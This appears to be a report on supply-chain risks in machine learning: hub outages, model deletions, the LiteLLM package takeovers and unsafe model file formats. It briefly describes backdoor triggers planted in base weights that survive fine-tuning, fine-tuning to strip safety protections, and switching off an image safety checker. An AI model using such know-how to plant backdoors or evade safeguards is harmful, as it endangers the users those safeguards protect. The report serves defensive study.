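A developer fine-tunes a model by training the base model's weights further on a smaller set of examples. The fine-tuned model retains much of what the base model learned. It usually keeps the tokenizer too, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, because the weights were trained with those particular numbers. It often keeps the same file format and settings so that the same loader can read it. A flaw in any of these can pass to the fine-tuned model.

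A fully fine-tuned model contains its own copy of the weights and keeps working if the base model disappears, whereas a project that depended on left-pad needed the package for every fresh install. An adapter, which is a small file of changes to a base model's behavior, cannot run without that model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the group of methods that produces adapters, accounted for 8.8 percent of 2025 downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail.

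When the developer of a base model publishes a corrected version, its descendants keep their copies of the old weights until their owners redo the fine-tuning. Those owners may never hear about the problem. Ma and colleagues point out that models have no equivalent of the public databases of known package vulnerabilities, and the lineage records are too incomplete to show whom to warn.

Stalnaker and colleagues mention that developers can use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety protections. Fine-tuning can also weaken a flaw, but not reliably. In 2020, Keita Kurita and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in a base model's weights that still worked after someone else had fine-tuned the model.

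Inspecting a base model before building on it has also become harder. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models with published training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2025.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million.

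Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer. He said users could still choose their software, cloud provider and chips, and would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or deploy from it.

Before Nvidia had confirmed the deal, TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported growing concern about the hub's neutrality. Nvidia's competitors need Hugging Face to distribute models that run well on their chips. Nvidia also publishes more than 500 models on the site and calls itself the largest contributor there. As owner, Nvidia could keep all of Huang's promises and still favor its own products in search results or default settings, or support its new chips sooner than others.

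The US Justice Department has asked similar questions. It wants to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report summarized in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). The inquiry may end without any attempt to block the deal.

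Huang resigned on November 12, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a successor, according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026). The commitment to openness appears in the securities filing as well as in Huang's own statements. Later managers could still change the policy, unless regulators make it a binding condition of the sale. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that on December 4 Nvidia was still aiming to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face remained a separate company.

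The sale would not change the HHI for hosting, because the same models would be on the same site, but it would put three layers of an AI deployment under one owner. Hugging Face now runs the hub and maintains the transformers library, and Nvidia makes the CUDA libraries. One management decision or court order could then affect all three layers at once. Nvidia's filing also warns that governments could restrict open models and that such restrictions could harm the platform.

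The sale could also make the hub safer. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, and Nvidia has far more money to spend on security and reliability. Huang said it would improve both. But Nvidia's promises mostly concern competition and do not include a plan for how users would get their models if the hub failed.

### Whether other hubs are independent

Developers can also get models from sources other than Hugging Face. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a similar Chinese hub, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer catalogues of models to their cloud customers. How well these alternatives protect against a failure at Hugging Face depends on how they get their model files.

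Alibaba can upload its Qwen models to ModelScope without going through Hugging Face. If it uploads them to each site separately, an outage or takeover at one leaves the other intact. A catalogue that stores a copy of a model from Hugging Face can still supply it during a Hugging Face outage, but if someone altered the file before it was copied, the catalogue has the altered version too. A catalogue that only lists a model and fetches it from Hugging Face when a customer asks can't supply it during an outage. These arrangements can look the same to a customer, so a company that wants a real backup has to ask where the file is stored and who put it there.

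Longpre and colleagues counted downloads only on Hugging Face, so their data cannot show how many models have an independent copy elsewhere. Large companies' models probably do, since those companies have other ways to distribute them. Individual users' models, which received 39 percent of downloads in 2025, are less likely to have one because their creators have less reason to maintain it.

A second copy also helps only if programs can find it. When a program uses the transformers library to load a model by its short name, such as "google-bert/bert-base-uncased", the library downloads it from Hugging Face unless someone has changed the settings or already stored the files. To use another site during an outage, a team would have to redirect its programs and check that the site has the same version. A backup protects only against failures of the host, because a copy of a flawed base model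 has the same flaw.

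## When a package, a model or the hub becomes unavailable

Builds failed when left-pad was removed because they downloaded the package every time they ran. A program that loads a model from Hugging Face is better protected, but only if the machine has loaded that model before, because the hub's download library saves every file it fetches to a cache on the machine's disk.

### From a model's name to its weights

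Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that when a server loads a model by name without specifying a version, the library first sends the hub a short request for the file's details, including its latest version and size. If the cache already has that version, the library uses it. Otherwise, it downloads the file. If the hub returns a server error or does not answer within ten seconds, the library looks in the cache for the version it last recorded as the latest, and stops with an error if it finds no copy.

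The library sends this request even when the cached file is up to date, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*. A team can avoid the request by turning on offline mode, which limits the library to cached files. The team can also pin the model to a commit hash, the identifier of one exact version. If the cache has the pinned file, the library doesn't contact the hub.

The fallback has two weaknesses for models that a team has not pinned, at least in that version of the code. First, the library records the latest version before downloading it, so if the download fails and the hub then goes down, the library looks for the new version and ignores the older copy on disk. Second, if a publisher deletes one file but leaves the repository (the folder that holds a model's files) up, the library stops with an error, even on machines that have the file. If the publisher deletes the whole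 repository, the library uses the cached copy, as it does in an outage.

### Which systems stop

A server that has already loaded a model keeps the weights in memory, so a hub outage does not interrupt it. It can also restart during the outage if its disk still has a cached copy of the weights or the team built them into its container image, the packaged set of files from which a server starts.

A new server with an empty disk cannot start. Services that add servers automatically when demand rises therefore can't grow, though their existing servers keep answering requests. Many containers lose their disk contents when they restart, which puts them in the same position as a new server. Automated tests often begin on an empty machine too.

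A deletion can cause failures long after it happens. In the forum thread *I am reporting this repository in order to understand whats going on*, a commenter explained that an app whose files have disappeared can keep running for years and fail only when it restarts.

Teams can also be wrong about having a local copy. In xzhang14's *Repository Not Found for url*, a student described a course exercise that was supposed to load Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, from a local folder. The folder was missing, so the code looked for the model on Hugging Face, where it was no longer available, and the exercise failed.

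### Outages at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *2024-04-22* (2024) describes a serious outage. The site became unstable at 8:45 a.m. on Monday, April 22, and did not recover until 3:51 p.m. It failed again for 49 minutes the next evening and for 18 minutes the morning after that.

Engineers needed two to three days to find the cause of the crashes. Each request for the details of all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, made the database list more than 300 apps that used it. A similar request for a dataset probably triggered the first crash. When pages stalled, users refreshed them, and the servers kept working on the abandoned requests along with the new ones. The engineers confirmed the cause by simulating 512 users requesting that model's details, which made the whole site slow or unresponsive. Heavy demand for one model could therefore make every other model unavailable.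 Hugging Face has since rewritten the slow queries and added time limits.

More recent incidents have mostly been smaller. Pingoru's *Is Hugging Face down?*, which copies the hub's status reports, counts 31 incidents since April 2026, typically lasting three hours. The table also draws on IsDown's *Outage in Hugging Face* (2026) and Pingoru's *Hugging Face incident* (2026).

| Start, 2026 | Duration | Effect |
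|---|---|---|
| April 14 | 35 minutes | Major outage of some services |
| June 10 | 3 hours 50 minutes | Slow downloads of large files in Asia |
| August 7 | 8 hours | Some downloads from Singapore failed, in short bursts |
| September 22 | 3 days | Slow downloads for some users in the Asia-Pacific region |
| September 24 | 16 hours | Some apps and jobs on Hugging Face's own graphics chips failed to start |

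On November 13, Hugging Face's *Degraded performance* (2026) reported another slowdown in Singapore, which affected files not yet stored there. A slow download that is a minor problem for a person waiting for a file can be a serious one for a service that needs a new server within minutes.

A copy of a model on the same hub is a poor backup if the hub itself is having trouble. In 2023 the models of sentence-transformers, a widely used family that includes all-mpnet-base-v2, disappeared from the hub until staff restored them. Some users switched to copies under other accounts but reported errors there too, in *Sentence-transformers Models no longer exists on hugging face*.

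### Mainland China without the hub

Users in mainland China have been without the hub for much longer. By late 2023 they could reach Hugging Face only through a virtual private network, L-Squared reported in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*. Hugging Face confirmed that the Chinese government had blocked it and called the block "regrettable", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*.

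The prediction looks wrong, at least for open models. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads and American developers 15.8 percent. Chinese developers could therefore still publish on the site and attract users. The figures don't measure how much time ordinary programmers lost to the block, and some people could get around it.

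Software makers adapted by changing where their programs download models. Xinference, a tool for running models, switches to Alibaba's hub ModelScope if the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to Xinference's *Download Sources*. Users still have to check that ModelScope has the model they want. ModelScope hosted more than 10,000 models when Hugging Face had more than a million, according to *The problem* (2026), an article from CNCF, a foundation for cloud software.

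Other programs switched to hf-mirror.com, a Chinese copy of Hugging Face. The video translation program pyVideoTrans used it by default for Chinese users, which made the mirror their single point of failure in place of Hugging Face. According to the program's documentation, the mirror became unstable and began to limit requests, so downloads often failed.

China's experience is thus good evidence that developers can manage without Hugging Face if they have time to arrange alternatives. It is weaker evidence that they could cope with a sudden global outage, when everyone would need alternatives on the same day.

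### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In late August 2024, the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. People had downloaded it more than 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

Stanford researchers had found links to child abuse images in the model's training data and identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The IEEE Spectrum writers had been asking Hugging Face why it hosted the model, and their article suggests that these questions prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down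 itself.

Programs that loaded the model from Runway's repository failed if they had no cached copy, and some programs that used a different model failed too. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, can load a model saved as a single file. It assembled some of these models using settings it looked up in Runway's repository. Dhruv Nair, who works on the library, warned users that this no longer worked unless they had Runway's files in their cache. Users without those files had to give the library the name of another repository with suitable settings.

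This is the closest known parallel to left-pad. A user could have several gigabytes of working weights on disk and be unable to load them because somebody else had deleted a few small files. Many of those users probably did not know they depended on Runway.

Copies of the model soon appeared. By September 7, an account called stable-diffusion-v1-5 was hosting one. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* lists 2.36 million downloads for that copy and one team member for the account. In the data from Longpre and colleagues, the copy received 2.4 percent of all downloads of models created in the following year, the second-highest share after DeepSeek-R1. Another copy, labeled an archive, received 1.1 percent.

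The same copying defeats removals meant to protect people. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed available on Civitai after Runway removed it.

### Who can delete what

npm's current rules would probably have prevented a removal like Runway's, since they let authors delete an older package only if it has few downloads and no public dependents. Hugging Face's rules are much looser. Anyone with write access to a repository can delete it, and Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* calls this irreversible but mentions no check for models or programs that depend on it. Owners can also make a repository private, which has the same effect on everyone else.

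PyPI's deletion policy has been closer to Hugging Face's than to npm's. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) described deletion on PyPI as "completely unrestricted" and proposed allowing it only within 72 hours of upload. After that, owners would only have been able to "yank" a release, which hides it from new users but leaves it available to projects that pinned it.

Their examples show how easily a deletion can go wrong. In July 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the package to get rid of PyPI's "critical" label, without realizing that this would also delete every old release. The deletion broke projects such as the testing tool pytest until PyPI's administrators restored the package. In April 2023 the makers of codecov deleted it after a long warning period, but many users ran it only in automated tests and had not seen the warnings. The makers later published one new release,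 but projects that had pinned an old one stayed broken.

Woodruff and Challande considered npm's check for dependents and rejected it. PyPI cannot reliably identify what depends on a package, because some packages determine their dependencies by running code during installation. The check is also open to abuse: somebody once published an npm package called "everything" that depended on every public package, which blocked deletions across the registry. The two withdrew their proposal in September 2025 because participants in the discussion had concluded that Python's formal proposal process might not be the right place to set PyPI's policy.

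A dependents check on Hugging Face would have a similar problem because most models there do not list a base model. A waiting period like the one proposed for PyPI would not need that information.

### Whether losing a model is as bad as losing left-pad

Large models take a long time to download, so teams that run them have a strong reason to keep their own copies, which gives some protection if the original becomes unavailable. But size also slows recovery if those copies are lost. CNCF gives the example of 200 servers that each need a 130-gigabyte model, for a total of 26 terabytes. Downloading the model again to all of them over a shared connection of 10 gigabits per second would take almost six hours. Teams do not have the same reason to keep copies of small files, and few had a reason to store a function as small as left-pad. The failures in 2023 and 2024 also involved small models and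 settings files of this kind.

Permissive licenses help with models, but they don't guarantee that programs will keep working. Left-pad's permissive license allowed a quick replacement, which still didn't fix every build. The copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a similar limitation, because programs that named Runway's repository did not find them automatically. In aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user thought the page was missing because of their own license status and asked for access, until someone pointed them to a copy. npm restored the original left-pad package within hours, but Runway's repository stayed deleted, so its users had to change their programs.

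A license also gives little protection if someone disputes the publisher's right to grant it. Before Runway removed the model, Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Stability later withdrew the request, as Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records. A successful claim could have applied to the copies as well.

Deleting a large model's weights is usually less disruptive than left-pad's removal was, because the people who rely on the weights most tend to have a copy. But if someone deletes a small file that many programs fetch by name, the disruption can be just as severe as left-pad's and may last longer.

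### When the missing part is a safeguard

Many AI systems use a second model to check the first one's output. If the checking model is unavailable, the system can either stop (fail closed) or continue without the check (fail open). Users notice immediately when a system fails closed, but failing open may look like normal service.

In the forum thread *Unable to load pytorch_model.bin for CompVis--stable-diffusion-v1-4*, a user's cache was missing the weights for Stable Diffusion 1.4's safety checker, which screens images for explicit content. Diffusers would not load the image generator without them. Failing closed in this way is safer than running without the checker, but it gives developers a reason to remove it. They can do so with one setting in Diffusers, which may be the fastest way to restore service during an outage.

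A library can also replace a missing model with a different one. In *Unable to load sentence transformer ( was previously working)*, avifin19 reported that after a request to the hub failed, the sentence-transformers library printed a warning and tried to build a new model with a default method. That attempt also failed, so the program stopped. If it had succeeded, the program could have continued with a model that measured similarity differently. In a filter that blocks messages resembling known harmful ones, this change could let some harmful messages through.

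When the hub is down, the download library normally returns the cached version of a model without a warning, so a server may keep using an old safety classifier after its publisher has fixed a flaw. The library does the same when the publisher has deleted the repository, so a company with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its cache could have kept using it without learning that Runway had withdrawn it.

None of these outage reports describes a system that ran without its safeguard, but this is weak evidence that none did, because a hub's status page covers the hub and not its customers' filters. A team can check its own system by blocking access to the hub on a test server with an empty cache, then sending a request that the filter should reject.

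## When a trusted package is taken over

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust in the xz-utils project before hiding a backdoor in it. The best-documented takeovers of machine learning packages happened much faster, because the attackers stole publishing access or found a way to publish without it. Attackers took over LiteLLM, a widely used package, in this way twice in 2026.

### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

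An application that uses models from several providers has to format its requests differently for each one. LiteLLM, a Python library, lets the application write every request in OpenAI's format and translates it for more than 100 models, according to *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) by Wiz, a cloud security company. A company can also run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server that passes requests from all its programs to the providers. Wiz reports that LiteLLM is present in 36 percent of cloud environments.

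Model providers identify customers by secret keys, so a proxy has to hold a key for each provider, and it often holds cloud credentials as well. Trend Micro, another security company, points out that this makes AI proxies valuable to attackers, although the March attackers were not specifically after AI systems.

### From a security scanner to two bad releases

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, attackers stole an access token, which works like a password for programs, from Trivy's project on the code-hosting site GitHub. A group known as TeamPCP used it on March 19, according to Akamai (2026). LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy automatically. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that a malicious version of the scanner copied credentials from LiteLLM's build system,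 and that the attackers later used them to publish their own releases. LiteLLM said only that it believed Trivy was the source.

LiteLLM's users do not install Trivy, so a graph of declared dependencies would not have shown that they depended on it. The graphs in the studies of npm and PyPI therefore miss some of the software that can compromise a package.

On Tuesday, March 24, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public source code, so anyone who read that code would have found nothing wrong. The xz attack had also relied on a difference between the public source and the released files.

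In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions collected cloud credentials, API keys, the keys administrators use to log in to other machines, and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to web addresses that imitated those of LiteLLM and a security company. On servers managed by Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the code in 1.82.8 also tried to install a lasting backdoor on every machine in the group.

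### A frozen laptop

FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research software, discovered the attack by accident. At 10:58, six minutes after 1.82.8 appeared, a code editor on one of its laptops started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM and downloaded the new version (FutureSearch, 2026). A bug made the malicious code start copies of itself without end, and the laptop froze. An engineer found the cause using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Andres Freund had similarly noticed the xz backdoor because it slowed down logins. Without the bug, the LiteLLM releases would probably have stayed up longer.

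According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the company then emailed PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers, and users began to discuss the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion with spam, and then someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned". Developers who looked there would have had trouble finding the warning. PyPI eventually quarantined the package, which stops new installs while staff investigate.

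### How long the releases were available

The most widely quoted figures come from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a follow-up based on PyPI's public download logs. It counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in the 46 minutes between the first upload and a quarantine at 11:25. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a similar window of about 40 minutes. But Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38, and PyPI's incident report (2026) gives an exposure of more than two and a half hours.

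| Source | Window on March 24, UTC | Length |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, until quarantine | From 10:39 | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 10:39–11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | Clock times not given | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | 10:39–13:38 | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM, advice to users | 10:39–16:00 | 5 hours 21 minutes |

PyPI is the best authority on this question because its staff imposed the quarantine. PyPI reported that the first warning arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which means 11:58 at the earliest. FutureSearch says it was the first to report the release to PyPI, so a quarantine at 11:25 would have come before anyone had reported it. The 11:25 time is probably a mistake, and the count of 46,996 downloads probably covers only the first part of the period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads over the whole period.

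PyPI's window is better than LiteLLM's five-hour window for estimating the number of downloads, but a company searching its own records for an infection should use the longest window. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that PyPI and LiteLLM did not finish deleting the packages until 16:00. Copies could remain in the caches of individual machines even after that.

### How exposure grows with time

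The number of downloads of a bad release is roughly the download rate multiplied by the time it is available. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,020 a minute. At that rate, a bad release would get about 10,000 downloads if PyPI removed it after ten minutes and about 61,000 if removal took an hour.

PyPI's figures give an average of about 780 downloads a minute over 152 minutes, but the rate varied. If FutureSearch counted the first 46 minutes correctly, the remaining 106 minutes had about 72,000 downloads, or 680 a minute. The length of the window still affected the total much more than these changes in the rate did.

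PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first warning. If downloads came at the average rate, users downloaded the bad releases about 56,000 times in that period, nearly half the total. Faster detection and a faster response to the warning would both have helped.

PyPI also used the download rate to estimate how many installs were unprotected. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The bad versions were installed at 40 to 50 percent of that rate, so PyPI concluded that this share of installs took the newest version. The estimate compares one Tuesday morning with a weekly average, and it would be lower with Snyk's higher figure of 3.4 million downloads a day.

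FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM and read the version rules of each one. Of these, 2,054, or 88 percent, allowed the bad releases. Most of those, 1,388 packages, set only a minimum version, and another 283 set no rule at all. The remaining 383 set an upper limit too high to exclude the bad releases. Only 209 packages required one exact safe version, and 74 set an upper limit low enough to exclude the bad releases.

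The 88 percent is a share of packages, regardless of how many users each has, while PyPI's 40 to 50 percent is a share of installs. Many teams also keep a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package their application uses. This protects their own builds even if a library they use allows any version of LiteLLM, but it does not protect other people who install a library the team has published. FutureSearch did not trace indirect dependents, so more than 2,054 packages could have brought in a bad release.

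### Downloads, machines and victims

Downloads can outnumber infected machines because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and researchers and mirrors may download a release without running it. The malicious code in version 1.82.7, which accounted for 14,532 of the downloads that FutureSearch counted, ran only on machines that loaded the proxy. FutureSearch treats each of the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 by pip, Python's standard installer, as a compromised environment. That count is probably too high if "environment" means a separate machine.

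Download counts can understate how many times a compromised package was installed, because they leave out installs from stored copies. The damage also depends on what each machine could access, so one build server with credentials for a company's whole cloud account can matter more than a thousand test machines that hold nothing sensitive.

FutureSearch was itself a victim, though it reported that the damage was minimal and no user data leaked. Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to help train AI models, told TechCrunch a week after the attack that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it.

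In August, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reported that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines. The second figure is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads, so most of those pipelines cannot have downloaded a bad release directly from PyPI. Some may have received one from a cache, or the figure may include pipelines that could have installed one but did not. Corgea (2026), a security company, also cautioned against reading too much into the August numbers.

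### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Two of the company's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, said in April that it was separating the stages of a build so that compromising one step would give an attacker access to less. On October 21, the rebuilt process "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key for an internal system that ran AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

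An attacker used it to enter the system on October 10. The agents there needed a GitHub token to propose changes to code, and LiteLLM had given them one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organization. The attacker could change every repository with that token. The attacker then collected tokens from two engineers and tried to redirect the release process to a malicious copy of LiteLLM. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token.

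Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

LiteLLM first stated publicly that the attacker had to overcome several independent security controls. The company later warned that parts of this statement were inaccurate, and the full account shows that the controls were not independent. The owner's token was a single point of failure for the whole release process because whoever held it could relax or remove the controls, including the rule about the physical device.

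The bad release was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, or 103 minutes. Most of the exposure came before LiteLLM learned of it, shortly before 13:00. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). That is about 480 a minute, well below the rate in March. Both attacks took place on a weekday at about the same time of day, so timing is unlikely to explain the difference. More teams may have pinned their versions after March, LiteLLM may have had fewer users by the second attack, or Wiz and PyPI may count downloads differently.

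Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run models at the owner's expense. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police had charged two alleged members of TeamPCP by then, but the October attacker had not been identified.

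### PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

The December 2022 attack on PyTorch did not require access to anyone's account. PyTorch publishes a nightly version for people who want to test unfinished features. That version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so someone uploaded a malicious package under it. The recommended install command searched both sites, and pip installed the attacker's package.

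The package copied login keys and other files from users' machines. Users downloaded it about 2,300 times from December 25 to December 30, about as many downloads as three minutes of exposure to LiteLLM produced in March 2026. PyTorch's stable version did not use torchtriton and was not affected. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

Ultralytics, which makes software for detecting objects in images, lost control of its package in December 2024. Attackers exploited a weakness in its automated build process and published releases that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The company replaced them with clean versions, but the attackers then published more malicious releases using a PyPI token that was still valid. PyPI found that the attackers had not exploited a security flaw in the registry. Ultralytics and LiteLLM both found that removing a malicious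 release does not help much if the attacker still has working credentials.

In May 2026, another attack put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the client library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing Mistral's package.

### Earned trust and stolen credentials

The attackers at Ultralytics and LiteLLM exploited build systems or stole credentials, and those at PyTorch took advantage of an unclaimed name. No maintainer knowingly gave them authority over a project, as happened with xz. The main reason is probably that the xz approach takes much longer. Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years before releasing the backdoor, while TeamPCP published its LiteLLM releases five days after the attack on Trivy. When thousands of build systems download a package every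 few minutes, an attacker who compromises it can benefit within hours.

The known cases probably overrepresent quick thefts, which are easier to notice than the slower method. Malware that copies every password it can find creates a lot of network traffic, and in LiteLLM's case it froze a laptop. A contributor who does useful work while waiting for an opportunity gives other developers no reason for suspicion, so a patient attacker could already be a maintainer of a machine learning package.

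The two kinds of attack also call for different protections. A second maintainer would have eased the pressure on Lasse Collin and could have reviewed Tan's work. But each additional person who can publish a package has credentials that an attacker can steal. LiteLLM required two engineers to take part in a release, which is a sensible defense against one dishonest engineer. The rule failed because the attacker had tokens belonging to more than one person. Adding maintainers makes a project safer only if they review each other's work and the theft of one account does not expose the others.

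### Who maintains the packages

Large companies pay for much of the best-known machine learning software. Google develops TensorFlow, and Hugging Face employs the people who maintain the transformers library. Meta created PyTorch and in 2022 transferred it to a foundation whose founding members also included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If a PyTorch maintainer burns out, several companies have the money and a strong reason to pay for a replacement.

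The packages these frameworks depend on are often much smaller projects. PyTorch requires sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and sympy requires mpmath, a library for very precise arithmetic. Fredrik Johansson started mpmath in 2007, and a few volunteers have maintained it. Most people who install PyTorch have no reason to know that mpmath exists, but an attacker who controlled it could run code on their machines. Even numpy, a widely used numerical library for Python, relied largely on volunteers for more than a decade before its first major grants in 2017.

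It is uncertain how common such thinly staffed packages are in machine learning. Tsakpinis and colleagues found that about four in ten of PyPI's most important packages appeared to have a single maintainer, but their study was not limited to machine learning. The number of maintainers also does not show whether anyone pays them or how carefully they protect their accounts.

Company funding did not prevent the known takeovers. LiteLLM, Ultralytics and Mistral's client library all belong to companies, and Trivy belongs to a security company, Aqua Security. Companies tend to build and publish software with elaborate automated systems, which need credentials that an attacker can steal. Commercial pressure can also weaken the controls, as it did when LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster. A volunteer who releases mpmath by hand once a year has fewer of these problems, but is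 more exposed to the kind of pressure that Jia Tan's supposed supporters put on Collin.

PyPI is another shared component with limited staff. People create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, and the incident report on LiteLLM names two security specialists whose jobs depend on funding from Alpha-Omega, a program that pays for open-source security work. PyPI has begun to automate part of the response by letting reports from trusted researchers trigger a quarantine. Such reports triggered the quarantine of the telnyx package in the same campaign, but only 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first warning, compared with 1 hour and 12 minutes for LiteLLM.

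## When loading a model file runs code

Some model formats contain instructions that the loader carries out, so a developer who loads a model file may run an attacker's code before using the model. Anyone can upload such a file to a hub, so unlike the LiteLLM attackers, an attacker may not need a way to publish under the name of a package that people already use.

A program that opens an ordinary data file, such as a photograph, just reads color values and draws them, so a malicious photograph can do harm only if the program has a bug. A model repository on Hugging Face usually holds a configuration file that describes the model's structure, one or more files of weights, and sometimes Python code. The loader reads the description, builds the structure and fills in the weights, and a stranger's code can run at any of these steps.

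### Pickle files

Python programmers have long saved objects with pickle, a module in the standard library. A pickle file is a short program that rebuilds the saved object, and loading the file runs that program. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of risky step the program can take: importing a function from a library on the machine, calling it, or altering an object that already exists. Real models need these steps. The file for an object detector, for instance, may call a Python function that looks up part of a layer. But the same steps can start another program or read the user's login keys.

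PyTorch's usual format is a pickle file inside a container. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, PyTorch now loads only the weights by default and limits the pickle program to an approved list of functions. Such limits also block some harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that another restricted loader, introduced in *PickleBall* (2025), failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, and that 36 of those failures were on object detectors from the YOLO family. A developer who hits such an error has a reason to turn the protection off.

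### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that loading a model file would not run code. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header in JSON, which lists names and values in plain text, followed by the raw numbers. The header can include some text about the model, but no part of the file is a program. Transformers and vLLM read the format directly.

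Other formats that store data instead of programs offer less protection than their descriptions suggest. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the formats of five frameworks. They found six previously unknown flaws in loading modes that developers had presented as secure, including the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks. Each flaw let a model file run any code an attacker chose. They also surveyed practitioners and found that describing a mode as secure made people trust it.

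| Format or mode | What the loader reads | Can a malicious file run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | A program that rebuilds a Python object | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch, weights only | A pickle program limited to approved functions | Only through a flaw |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, plus weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras, safe mode | A JSON description, plus weights | Only through a flaw |
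| Safetensors | Weights and some text | Only if a library misuses the text |

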